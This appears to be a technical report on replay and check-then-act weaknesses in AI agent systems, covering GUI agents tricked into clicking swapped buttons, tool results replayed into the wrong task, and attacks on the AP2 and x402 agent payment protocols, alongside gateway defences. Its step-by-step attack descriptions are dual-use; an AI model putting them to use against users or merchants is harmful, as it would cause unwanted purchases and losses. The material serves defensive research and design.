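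In both cases the check itself was wrong, so nothing had to change between the check and the action. A correct check can still fail if the program then uses the original path again. *CVE-2026-34452 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an example. One version of Anthropic's Python SDK followed links to confirm that a path led inside the memory folder, but then passed the original path to the code that read and wrote files. An attacker who could write to that folder could point a link at a harmless file, wait for the check to pass and then redirect the link.

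Using the path the check produced would have been safer, but a path only names its target, so an attacker who can rename folders may still be able to replace one of the folders in the path with a link.

The program can avoid this by opening the file first, checking which file was opened, and doing everything else through the handle the operating system returns. The handle refers to the file itself, so later changes to the path have no effect. But a handle works only inside a running program, so the server can't send it to an agent as text or keep it after a restart. Other programs can also still edit the file's contents, so a program that has approved the contents needs to compare their hash as well.

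When a program writes a file, it can combine the check with the action. Glama's *write file* shows how later code for the Filesystem server does this. The server tries to create the file only if nothing exists at that path. If something does, the server writes to a temporary file with a random name, then renames it over the target in one atomic operation. Renaming replaces a link instead of following it, so a link that an attacker adds after the check can't redirect the write. This method replaces the whole file, which is wasteful when adding one line to a large log. It also doesn't help if the attacker swaps the folder.

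### Clicks on a screen that has changed

Some agents operate a computer by taking a screenshot, choosing a position and clicking there. The operating system delivers the click to whatever is at that position when the click arrives. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between screenshot and click on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

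A target that changes between the check and the action causes mistakes even without an attacker. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to screen information that was outdated, described something nonexistent or didn't match the live target. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) compared agents on screens that kept changing. One agent succeeded in 96% of trials when late responses still counted, but in 29% when they didn't.

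Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap* (a different paper with the same title), used the delay to attack agents on Android phones:

1. The user asks the agent to write a note in an app that the attacker controls.
2. The agent takes a screenshot and starts working out where to tap for a new note.
3. Meanwhile, the notes app opens a shopping app, which Android allows without special permission.
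4. The shopping app's "Purchase" button is where the new-note button was, so the agent's tap buys something.

The delay between screenshot and tap averaged between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and task. The researchers tested six agents on 15 goals, such as sending a text message or installing an app, and every agent carried out at least ten of them. None of the 67 virus scanners on one service flagged the notes app, which contains no obviously malicious code.

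Confirmation questions were much less effective when the attacker had prepared the agent for them. When a request to delete files appeared unexpectedly, the agents refused in 59 of 60 trials. When the notes app had first displayed "Cache exhausted, please clean", they agreed in 34 of 60. A bank therefore shouldn't treat a click on "Confirm" as the user's approval if an agent could have made it.

Xu's desktop attacks require more access, because the attacker must already have software running in the user's session. In one, the software raised a hidden window over a "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot. Claude clicked the attacker's window in all 45 trials, GPT-4o in 57.8% of trials and Qwen3.6-plus in none. The misses occurred only because GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus clicked slightly lower, and an attacker could move the window to match.

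Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click. It checks the area around the target, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows, and cancels the click if they have changed too much. In tests with Claude, it stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen and added a delay of less than 0.1 seconds. It raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but would probably raise many on a real desktop, because it cancels a click if 0.2% of the screen outside the target area changes. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, that is about the size of a 64 × 64 icon, so a new chat message could stop a payment.

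A second screenshot taken before the click could not reveal a transparent layer that the attacker had added to a web page, because the page looked exactly the same. The layer caught the click and sent the order form to the attacker. The defence cancelled one click in 45, and an unrelated animation caused that cancellation. Detecting this attack requires checking the page's code as well as its appearance.

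Some browser agents already use the page's code to choose a particular button instead of clicking at a position. Jiang and colleagues tested ten browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The three that reliably chose buttons this way weren't fooled by pop-ups or moving advertisements. If their button disappeared, the click usually failed instead of landing on something else.

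All ten agents failed when the information on the page changed. In one test, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The agent read a price of $500, but the price had risen to $700 by the time it clicked "Buy". The agent needed to check the price again before clicking. A better reference to the button wouldn't have helped, because the agent clicked the right button.

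When a target changes, a gateway can sometimes update the action instead of cancelling it. In Chen and Wang's test with a moving balloon, an agent that clicked on the balloon's original position always missed at higher speeds. When software updated the position just before the click, the agent always hit the balloon, although the model was no faster. A gateway could safely do the same if a "Pay" button moves down the page. If the amount or account has changed, it should ask the user again.

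### Comparing versions at the moment of writing

When an agent uses a service through a tool instead of a screen, the service can refuse a request that relies on old information. Many databases and web services give each record a version number that changes with every edit. For the saved payee, the check could work like this:

1. The gateway reads the "Acme Supplies" entry, which is at version 17 and lists account 44170093.
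2. The user approves the $500 transfer to that account.
3. The gateway asks the bank to pay only if the entry is still at version 17.
4. The bank compares the versions and makes the payment in one atomic step. If somebody has edited the entry, it is now at version 18 and the bank refuses.

Web services can receive this kind of condition in a request header called `If-Match`.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested such checks on a database with 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They made another program change the data at the worst possible moment. Without any check, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. Reading the record again just before a separate write still left 45.5% unsafe, because the change came between the read and the write. When the database compared the version as part of the write, none of 3,520 attempts was unsafe.

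A version check also blocks actions after harmless changes. If somebody corrects the supplier's phone number, the version changes and the bank refuses the payment. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the version check blocked 80% of the writes that would have been safe despite a change. That percentage depends on how they built the tests, because the check blocks a write whenever its record has changed, and 80% of the harmless changes were to that record. A single counter for the whole system blocked all of the safe writes.

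A more precise method is to check the facts that matter, such as whether the entry still lists account 44170093. This blocked none of the harmless changes, and 74.4% of all attempts ended safely and successfully, compared with 38.1% under the version check. But it works only for facts the developer has thought of. In tests of five dangers that the conditions didn't cover, all five got through. For payments, where a wrong transfer is worse than a delay, the version check is probably the better default.

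The gateway should record the version itself instead of taking it from the model's proposal. When the researchers relied on the version in the proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version number from the one it had been given. If a model is given version 17 but writes 18, and somebody then edits the record, making it version 18, the numbers match and the outdated write goes through.

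These checks take well under a millisecond, so speed is no reason to avoid them. Locking the record is another option, but holding the lock while a model runs or a user decides would block other users of the record, so the service should lock it only for the final check and write. None of this works if the fact to be checked is in another company's system, because the bank can't check that system and move the money in one atomic step.

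### Websites the agent doesn't control

A website treats a browser agent like any other visitor. It usually gives the agent no way to attach a condition to a click, and the agent can't stop the page from changing while the model reasons.

Jiang and colleagues therefore have the browser record changes to the page's code and layout while the model is choosing an action. Just before the click, their software checks this record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the click and tells the user. They ran each of their 14 cases ten times. The agent never failed with this defence in place, but without it the agent failed in every case, even when its instructions included a warning. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

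About 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the click. Suppose the model's reasoning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every time in that range equally likely, and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds. If *w* is shorter than the range, an attacker who schedules one change to the page has at best this chance of hitting the gap:

*w* / (*b* − *a*)

For reasoning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice the researchers succeeded less often, with two hits in 1,000 trials using a fixed time and three in 1,000 using random times. The risk to one user is small, but a malicious shop visited by 10,000 agents could expect 20 to 30 successes. The defence also interrupts agents on honest websites that keep refreshing their advertisements.

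Closing the gap completely would require changes to browsers. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent briefly freeze part of a page, or submit a click that takes effect only if a condition holds, such as the button not having moved. Browsers don't offer either yet. Even a frozen page might show an old price if the shop has changed it on its server, so for purchases the shop also has to enforce the condition. If the shop can't, the user can set the limit elsewhere, for example by giving the agent a payment card that declines anything above $600.

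## Tool results replayed into the wrong task

The checks described so far examine the requests an agent sends. But an agent chooses each request based on the results of earlier ones, and a genuine result can reach the wrong task. *TRAP* calls this tool-result misbinding. In its main example, one task is to look up the status of order 1837. The system delivers the result to a separate task, in which the agent is supposed to cancel order 2941. The agent treats the result as evidence for its own task and cancels order 1837 instead.

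The result is accurate and unaltered, so a signature on it would verify. The cancellation is a new request from the right session, so it passes a nonce or session check. An action digest would catch the mistake if the user had approved cancelling order 2941 specifically, but an agent with general permission to cancel orders has no such digest.

*TRAP* defines the problem with a function B(*r*, *C*), which equals 1 if result *r* is valid in context *C* and 0 if it isn't. The context includes the task, the state of outside systems and how far the work has progressed. Misbinding occurs when B(*r*, *C*) = 1 in the context *C* that produced *r*, but an agent uses *r* in another context *C*′ where B(*r*, *C*′) = 0. An agent therefore can't tell whether a result is safe to use by inspecting the result alone.

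### How results go astray

Results can reach the wrong place when software stores them or sends them through shared channels. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a 2023 case in which ChatGPT's servers kept user data in a cache and reused a pool of connections to it. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next, unrelated request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but leftover data of the expected type looked valid. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it.

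Agent software has had similar faults. GCVE lists a flaw in MCP's TypeScript SDK, CVE-2026-25536, that sent correct results to the wrong clients. *TRAP* cites a production report from LangGraph.js in which state from one conversation contaminated another and affected its later tool calls. In a LangChain forum post, *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams*, a developer traced leaked messages to a list that parallel runs shared when each should have had its own copy. These reports show that results do end up in the wrong place without an attacker, but not how often.

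An attacker might also misdeliver a result deliberately. *TRAP* assumes the attacker can deliver an old result to the wrong task, but can't change the result, bypass the gateway's checks or alter the outside system directly. Any harm therefore has to come from something the agent decides to do.

### How ReplayBench works

The researchers built a benchmark called ReplayBench, with 19 scenarios that include email, payments, prescriptions and smart homes. In each test, a source task makes a real call to a simulated tool. The software saves the result and later delivers it, unchanged, to a target task. There are four kinds of failure:

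- *Wrong object.* The result concerns a different order, file or account.
- *Outdated context.* The result concerns the right object, but something has changed since, such as the user revoking permission.
- *Duplicate effect.* The agent has already acted on the result, and acts on it again.
- *Wrong order.* The result arrives at the wrong point in the workflow, for example an approval that arrives after a cancellation.

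A recovery program can read the result from a database, a worker can take it from a message queue, or a resumed session can restore it from a cache. The route made little difference in tests with GPT-5.5, where error rates ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. This is unsurprising, because all three deliver the same text to the agent at the same point.

ReplayBench measures whether the result reaches the agent, whether the agent requests a wrong action, whether the gateway accepts that action, and whether the outside system ends up in the wrong state. A separate program checks the final state, so the benchmark doesn't rely on the agent's account of what happened.

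### Large differences between models

The main test used wrong-object replays with eight models, three agent frameworks and seven scenarios, running ten trials for each of the 168 combinations. On average, 64.9% of trials ended in the wrong state. In 64 combinations, all ten trials did.

Claude Opus 5 had a mean error rate of 0.019 and Qwen3.8-Max had 0.219. The other six models ranged from 0.610 for GPT-5.6-Sol to 0.967 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The choice of model accounted for about 74% of the variation, the scenario for 6% and the framework for less than 1%. But the framework occasionally had a large effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash never made the error in the email scenario with LlamaIndex, but always made it with OpenAI's Agents SDK.

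Nearly every replayed result reached the agent, and the gateway accepted nearly every wrong action, so the outcome depended mostly on whether the model acted on the result. In the email scenario, GPT-5.5 ignored results from unrelated tasks, such as a calendar check. But in the file-sharing scenario, it acted on the result in every trial that replayed one from an unrelated task, verifying a payee.

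The experimenters caused every misdelivery, so 0.649 is an estimate of how often harm follows when a result is misdelivered, not of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

The wording of the task probably raised the rate too. *TRAP* prints the full prompt for one email case, in which the user tells the agent to verify attachment B first. The user also tells the agent that it "may act now using that object_id" if the check is still running and the session already contains an approved object. An agent that then sends attachment A has misunderstood the task, but the prompt made the mistake easy. The main test probably used similar wording, because the researchers reused its matching runs for this case. A plain request to send attachment B would be a fairer test. The ranking of the models is more informative than the average, although a different prompt could change the ranking too.

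Ten trials are also too few to show that a model is immune. Qwen3.8-Max made no errors in ten file-sharing trials with LlamaIndex, but its error rate was 0.07 when the researchers extended the test to 30.

### Why the full benchmark gives 0.989

The paper also reports an error rate of 0.989 on the full benchmark, which covers 19 scenarios, four kinds of failure and three routes. This figure comes from a single model and framework, GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex. GPT-5.5 was already one of the more vulnerable models in the main test, with a mean of 0.876.

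The full benchmark also includes the three kinds of failure that the main test left out, and GPT-5.5 failed every trial of these. Of the 228 combinations, 57 involved the wrong object and had a mean error rate of 0.954. The other 171 all had a rate of 1.00, so the overall mean is:

(57 × 0.954 + 171 × 1.00) / 228 ≈ 0.989

Other models did almost as badly on these three kinds of failure. The researchers tested all 24 combinations of model and framework in the file-sharing scenario. Every trial failed for 22 combinations when results were outdated, for 21 when they were duplicated, and for 21 when they were in the wrong order. Qwen3.8-Max had rejected every result about the wrong file in the main test, but it failed every trial in this one.

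A model can notice when a result names the wrong file, but an old approval for the right file can look exactly like a new one. Even a careful model can't detect that problem by reading the approval, and would have to look up the current state again before acting.

### Warnings to the agent

In the file-sharing scenario, showing GPT-5.5 the result's age and two version markers helped only when the result was very old, cutting the error rate from 1.00 to 0.60. The agent still made the error in every trial when the result was new or moderately old.

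In another test, changing the file's state did not affect the error rate, but explicitly telling the agent that the user had revoked its permission cut the rate to 0.20. In one of the remaining failures, the agent shared the file without mentioning the revocation. If the gateway has a record of the revocation, it should refuse the action instead of relying on the model to heed a warning.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in 18 older models. Each model had to decide whether to call a tool again or answer from an earlier result, and the researchers compared its choices with people's. Random guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect, but training on examples helped considerably.

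A warning that a file has changed seems to help mainly when it makes the agent reread the file. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) gave three newer models 40 questions to answer from files. After an agent read a false statement in a file, they corrected the file. Depending on the model, agents answered 37.5% to 60% of questions correctly without a warning, and 57.5% to 77.5% with one. After the warning, the GLM 5.2 agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't.

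Concord, the researchers' prototype, updates the old text in the agent's context. If the change is too large, it removes the text and makes the agent read the file again. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. However, it detects only edits made through one tool, and it doesn't correct plans or summaries that the agent has already based on the old text.

### Replayed results and planted instructions

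Some models that resisted prompt injection still accepted replayed results. *TRAP* compared the same tasks and genuine results with and without an added instruction to ignore the user and act on the wrong object. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ignored the instruction in every valid trial, but acted on the unaltered result every time. GLM-5.3 also made no errors with the instruction, but had error rates of 0.60 and 0.80 without it.

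This is strange because the version with the instruction still contained the misleading approval. The obvious attack may have made the models less likely to rely on anything around it. In one trace, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected the instruction, then tried again to verify the correct attachment. A subtler instruction might have worked better, so the comparison doesn't show that replay is generally the stronger attack. Qwen3.8-Max showed the opposite pattern in the file-sharing scenario, where its error rate was 0.20 for injection and zero for replay.

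A filter that searches tool results for suspicious instructions would find none in a replayed result, because the real tool produced all of the text.

### Three checks at the gateway

*TRAP* tested three defences that don't depend on the model's judgement:

| Defence | What the gateway requires | Where it stops the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Call-ID binding | The result has the identifier of the call that the agent is waiting for | Before the agent sees the result |
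| One-shot ticket | The action comes with an unused ticket from the current session | Before the action takes effect |
| World-state epoch | The object's state number hasn't changed since the tool produced the result | Before the action takes effect |

Call-ID binding resembles a nonce challenge in reverse, because the agent's side issues a value and the answer must match it. It also works as a session check, since each pending call belongs to one task. The identifiers must be unique across all clients, or the mix-up in the TypeScript SDK could happen here too.

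A one-shot ticket combines a nonce with a session check. A world-state epoch applies a version check, like the one on the saved payee, to the result an agent relies on. The epoch number goes up whenever somebody revokes a permission or completes or cancels an action.

The researchers tested all four kinds of failure in the file-sharing scenario and wrong-object replays in the email scenario. Error rates ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 without a defence and fell to zero with each of the three defences. With tickets or epochs, the agent still requested the wrong action in at least 80% of trials, but the gateway blocked it every time.

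These tests used only GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex. The choice of model matters less here than in the main test, because a gateway that compares two identifiers returns the same result whichever model made the request. The simulated tools are a bigger limitation. In a sandbox, the gateway can detect every change to a file and increase its epoch. A gateway that relies on an outside bank may not detect an edited payee unless the bank provides a version number.

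It is also unclear why epochs stopped every wrong-object replay. If nothing has happened to order 1837 since the lookup, its epoch is still current, so by the paper's description the gateway should allow the cancellation. A developer who wants to prevent this error should also check that the object matches the one in the user's request.

### Comparing only the object

The researchers tried that comparison alone as a simpler defence. The gateway withheld any result whose object didn't match the current task's, and checked the object again when the agent requested an action. This stopped the wrong-object replays, but every duplicate got through because the agent was sharing the right file a second time.

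The comparison also allowed the forbidden action in all ten trials with outdated results and all ten with out-of-order results. The recorded final error rate is zero for both only because the test reset the files before measuring the final state. A target check therefore can't replace a nonce or a version check.

The gateway also needs the right target. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested a lock that makes an agent keep using the first object it chose. When the researchers deliberately made that choice wrong, the lock increased the number of wrong actions from 907 to 2,746, because it carried the mistake into every later step. Having a second model call reread the user's original instruction instead cut wrong actions by 79%. For the $500 transfer, the gateway should take the account number from the user's approval, not from the agent's first lookup.

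### Wrong reports and interrupted tasks

A misplaced result can do harm without causing a wrong action. Suppose the agent asks whether the supplier's $500 invoice is still unpaid and receives "paid" from a task about another invoice. It tells the user that the invoice is settled and does nothing more. Tickets and epochs don't help, because there is no action for the gateway to refuse. Call-ID binding would stop the result from reaching the agent.

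But call-ID binding can't detect a result that reached the right task and then went out of date, because the identifier was correct when the result arrived. The gateway needs an epoch or a fresh lookup to catch the change, so it makes sense to combine these defences.

Strict checks could also interfere with recovery from a crash. *TRAP* reports that none of the three defences blocked a legitimate action and that the agent completed its task afterwards in every valid trial. But the researchers turned off the replay for this part of the test and let the agent make a new lookup, so they didn't test whether an agent could safely reuse its own saved result.

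An agent that crashes just after a payment may need the saved receipt replayed to it when it restarts. If the restored agent makes a new call with a new identifier, call-ID binding will reject that receipt, and the agent may try to pay again. *ACRFence* would return the recorded receipt, and a ledger such as CapLease would stop the second payment. The gateway could also save the pending call's identifier with the task, so that the genuine receipt still matches after a restart.

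### Information that an agent stores on purpose

Agents that serve several people can make a related mistake through shared memory. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a hospital database. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition, then applies it to a question from another user who means the calendar year, and gives the wrong number.

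In tests with GPT-4o, such harmless notes changed between 57% and 71% of later answers that had previously been correct. Call-ID binding wouldn't prevent this, because the agent retrieves the note through a proper call for the current task. Yang and colleagues had a model remove personal conventions before the agent stored anything. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a shared chat workspace, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the medical databases, where the agent also stores and reuses code.

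## Agent payments: the three checks working together

A payment needs a nonce to prevent repeats, a session check to prevent use in another session, and target validation to catch a changed target. Most tool developers decide for themselves what a signature should cover, but payment protocols specify the signed fields, so anyone can compare them with the ways a payment can go wrong.

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released x402 the same year to let programs pay for a web page or online service within an ordinary web request.

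### What an AP2 mandate covers

AP2 records permission in mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the April 2026 version, requires two for each purchase. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may order the goods. A Payment Mandate shows that the agent may pay for them, and goes to the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's card details.

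The merchant signs first. It draws up the order, with its items and prices, and both mandates then contain a hash of the signed order. A Payment Mandate for one order therefore fails if someone attaches it to another. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a finished Payment Mandate must contain:

- the hash of the merchant's order;
- the payee;
- the amount and currency;
- the card or other means of payment;
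- the mandate's type and version.

UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires software to put this data into a standard form before signing it. AP2 also requires merchants to use a type of signature that differs each time, so that nobody can work out from the hash what a customer ordered. This helps distinguish a replayed order from a new one, because an identical $500 order next month will have a different hash.

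AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes who signs for the user. If the user is present, a trusted screen displays the finished mandates, and its software must not rely on a language model. After the user approves, the software signs with a key tied to the user's digital credential, or the agent's provider signs with its own key. The second option is simpler, but it requires every merchant to trust that every provider asked for the user's approval.

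A user who will be away can sign an open mandate, which sets limits such as permitted sellers and a maximum price, and names the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that order with its own private key and presents both mandates. The merchant and the credential provider check the signatures and the limits that concern them, and must refuse if they don't recognize a limit. A thief who copies the open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

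Mandates don't have to expire, but AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task. The open mandates in its documentation's examples last an hour.

### Who records that a mandate has been spent

AP2 gives much of this job to the agent. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a signed rejection. After a success, it has to narrow what the open mandate allows, which often means never using it again.

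This is an odd choice, because the same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. It requires ordinary code to carry out the protocol's checks, which helps if planted text has confused the model. But an attacker who controls the agent's computer and key could sign two closed mandates under one open mandate and place orders at two shops. Each shop would find its order within the limits and would not know about the other order.

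The credential provider could notice, because it receives both Payment Mandates. AP2 has optional limits on total spending and on the number of payments, and the provider must keep a record of earlier payments to enforce either. A user who wants a single purchase should probably rely more on that record than on the agent to stop after one.

The rule also leaves the agent stuck if a receipt goes missing. The agent hasn't received a rejection, so it can't try again, and the supplier may go unpaid until somebody asks what happened.

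### The eBay study

In February 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, examined the first version of AP2. The researchers, who work at eBay, found that it relied on signatures and expiry times. It didn't require anyone to make sure that a mandate was used only once, or to compare the situation in which an agent used it with the one the user had approved. They describe four resulting failures:

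- An agent that retries too eagerly sends the same mandate twice.
- Someone uses a mandate for one task or merchant in another.
- Details leak from a mandate, and someone uses them to authorize an unintended action.
- Someone copies a mandate from debugging logs and replays it.

Their solution is a gateway between the agent and the merchant. It works as follows:

1. The gateway checks the signature and refuses any mandate older than a set limit, such as 60 seconds.
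2. It hashes the identifiers of the task, agent and merchant together with the permitted scope, and compares the result with a hash inside the signed mandate.
3. It records the mandate's nonce in one atomic step, and refuses the request if the nonce is already there.

A simulation tested this with a fake merchant and up to 10,000 requests a second. The full gateway stopped all of the attacks with no false alarms, while a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. With nonces alone, the gateway stopped repeats in the same context but let through mandates redirected to another task or merchant. With the context hash alone, it stopped the redirected mandates but let through the repeats.

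As in other tests of fixed rules, the 100% figure mostly confirms that the code works. Comparing the two checks is more useful because it shows that a payment service needs both.

At the highest load, verification took 3.72 milliseconds. Checking the signature took 2.51 milliseconds of that, so the new checks added about 1.2 milliseconds. At the lowest load, the three parts took exactly 2.500, 0.200 and 1.000 milliseconds, which suggests the simulation may have used preset delays. The real delay is probably small anyway, but it will depend on how quickly the gateway can reach its nonce store.

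The paper underestimates how much storage nonces need. It reports a peak of about 12 megabytes, even when the gateway kept nonces for 300 seconds, because the test lasted only ten seconds. At 10,000 requests a second, that is 100,000 nonces of roughly 120 bytes each. A gateway that ran continuously at that rate and kept each nonce for 60 seconds would need about 72 megabytes, which is still manageable.

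Fast clocks are a more serious problem. The published algorithm rejects old mandates but not ones dated in the future, so the gateway can delete a mandate's nonce too early and then accept a copy of the mandate.

### AP2's second version

The eBay figures don't describe the current version of AP2, which added defences against replay. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed that version in *Beyond the Mandate* and listed 48 threats, eight of them high-risk in at least one of five setups of the protocol. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight high-risk threats.

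Even if the cryptography is sound and developers follow AP2's rules for building mandates, an attacker could manipulate what the agent reads before anyone signs, including product listings, tool results and messages from other agents. The mandate would then carry a valid signature for a purchase the user didn't want. A user who reads the trusted screen might notice this, but one who has signed an open mandate and left would have no chance to.

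### How x402 moves money

x402 is already in wide use. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, put the total at about 130 million transactions by May 2026, although monthly volume had fallen since late 2025. Nearly all the payments use USDC, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar. A typical payment goes like this:

1. The agent requests something from a server, which replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price and an address to pay.
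2. The agent's wallet signs a transfer, and the agent repeats the request with the signed transfer attached.
3. The server sends the transfer to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the payer's balance and submits the transfer to a blockchain.
4. The server delivers what the agent asked for.

The signed transfer specifies the payer, the payee's address, the amount, its validity period and a nonce. The signature also covers the identities of the blockchain and the currency's contract, which is the program on the blockchain that keeps everyone's balances. A copy therefore fails on another blockchain or with another currency, much as a token fails at a service outside its audience.

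The contract records the nonce and moves the money in one atomic step. This avoids most of the problems with nonce lists on ordinary servers. Every server relies on the same list, the list survives restarts, and a crash can't leave the nonce recorded but the money unmoved, or the reverse.

But the contract can't stop semantic replay, because each transfer the wallet signs has a new nonce. The signature shows only that someone with the wallet's key, possibly the agent acting alone, agreed to pay. Developers can fill this gap by combining AP2 with x402. AP2's sample code uses mandates to record the user's permission and x402 to make the payment.

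### What the x402 signature leaves out

The signed transfer doesn't identify the item the agent is buying. Ling and colleagues signed a payment for one item and used it to get another at the same price, which worked in all 100 attempts. None of Coinbase's four official software kits had an effective check against this. The Java kit compared the item with the request, but it read the item's name from a part of the message that the signature didn't cover, so an attacker could change it.

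The merchant still receives the right amount. The harm comes when the items differ in something other than price, for example if one is sold out or requires proof of identity. Many sellers are exposed, since 38% of the 868 hosts in Coinbase's directory offered several items at one price. Ling and colleagues propose adding a hash of the whole web request to the signed data, which is the same idea as an action digest.

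A second kind of x402 payment, for services whose cost isn't known in advance, has a weaker signature because the user signs only a spending cap. The seller deducts the actual cost afterwards, and the individual deductions have no nonces. At one AI service, the researchers sent 50 requests at once under a cap of one cent. Each request passed the balance check because none of the others had been charged yet. The service answered all 50 but collected payment for only four, losing almost 98% of what it was owed. Moving the full cap into a holding account before starting work would prevent this, but would require an extra blockchain transaction.

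### The $500 transfer in both designs

Suppose the supplier accepts AP2 and treats its invoice as an order. AP2's first versions focus on cards, so the $500 would be a card payment. The supplier signs the invoice, the user approves both mandates on the trusted screen, and the credential provider issues a payment token for that invoice. The supplier checks the Checkout Mandate against its own copy and has its processor take the payment. With x402 instead, the supplier's server requests $500 in USDC, and the agent's wallet signs the transfer.

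| What goes wrong | AP2 | x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends an exact copy | The receiver refuses it, if it has recorded the mandate or order as used | The currency's contract refuses the used nonce |
| The agent asks again with new evidence | The user has to approve again or, if the user is away, the agent must wait for a rejection | Nothing stops it, unless the wallet keeps its own count |
| Another session uses the approval | The order hash limits it to the same invoice, and an open mandate also needs the agent's key | Nothing stops it until the transfer expires, but the money can only go to the supplier |
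| Someone changes the payee after approval | The signature no longer matches | The signature no longer matches |

Neither protocol ties a payment to the user's chat. A user might cancel a payment because the supplier has withdrawn the invoice, and a colleague's agent might then find the approval in a log. AP2 relies on the supplier to compare the mandate with the current order and refuse the payment. With x402, anyone who finds the signed transfer can submit it, and the supplier receives $500 for the withdrawn invoice. The context hash from Lan and colleagues would help in either case, provided every payment had to pass through the gateway.

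x402 is stricter about the payee, because it names the address that receives the money. An AP2 mandate identifies the merchant by an identifier, a name and sometimes a website. If a thief changes the bank account that the payment processor has on file for that merchant, the mandate still matches, just as an approval for a saved payee does after somebody edits the entry.

The address in x402 comes from the server, however, so it is only as trustworthy as the agent's choice of server. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) added one fake seller with a carefully written description to each category of a simulated directory. Three language models chose the fake seller about 70% of the time, and every signature in such a payment would be correct.

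### Paying once and receiving twice, or not at all

The blockchain can guarantee that a payment moves money only once, but it cannot control what the server delivers. Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a public service on a test network. In the attack's most successful round, the service delivered 248 times and was paid once, a tenth of a cent.

Ling and colleagues ran a similar test with real money, using Coinbase's own facilitator and a merchant they had set up. In 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous copies, the merchant delivered twice in three of the rounds. The rates in the two tests aren't comparable because they depend on how each server orders its steps. In both cases, the server delivered after checking the payment but before the contract had rejected the copies.

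Goods can also leak without a second request reaching the seller. Many websites use caches, which store pages and serve them to later visitors. When Li and colleagues put a common cache in front of a paid page, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the stored copy. Setting a header to stop caches from storing the page reduced that number to zero, but none of the three software kits they examined added the header automatically.

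A server may also deliver after receiving a payment that the blockchain later reverses. This happened in up to 5.18% of simulated cases, but the researchers had set the chance of a reversal at 5%, so the result mostly reflects that assumption. They observed no natural reversals. Waiting for 12 more blocks removed the risk in the simulation but took about 25 seconds, which is a reasonable delay for a $500 payment but too long for a one-cent web page.

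The opposite failure is a payment without a delivery. Anyone who sees the signed transfer, such as the operator of a component that decrypts traffic, can submit it to the blockchain before the facilitator does. Li and colleagues did this on a test network. The payer's money went to the seller, but the facilitator's attempt then failed because the nonce had already been used, and the server replied that payment was still required. The attacker gains nothing directly, but a dishonest seller could use the same method to keep the payment and deliver nothing. Li and colleagues suggest naming the facilitator in the signed data and having the contract reject submissions from anyone else. They reported the problem to Coinbase.

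A slow blockchain can produce the same result without an attacker. The facilitator reports a failure if it stops waiting before the blockchain confirms the transfer, but the payment may still go through moments later. An agent that responds to the failure by signing a new transfer will then pay twice.

To prevent double delivery, Li and colleagues recommend that the server record each payment and the item it bought in one atomic step before delivering. The server has to keep this record for longer than the payment stays valid. But a strict version of this rule can leave a buyer who has paid without the item. In their example code, the server records the payment before asking the facilitator to verify it, and treats any later request with the same payment as a replay. If the connection breaks after the money has moved, the server refuses the buyer's legitimate retry.

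The server can avoid this by saving the response with the payment and sending it again when the same buyer retries, as services do with idempotency keys. This works well for a web page or a data file, because a second copy costs the seller almost nothing, but not for a $500 order of office supplies that arrives a week later. AP2's signed receipts would help the user in a dispute over such an order, since they record that the supplier accepted it and the processor took the money, but they aren't evidence that anything arrived.
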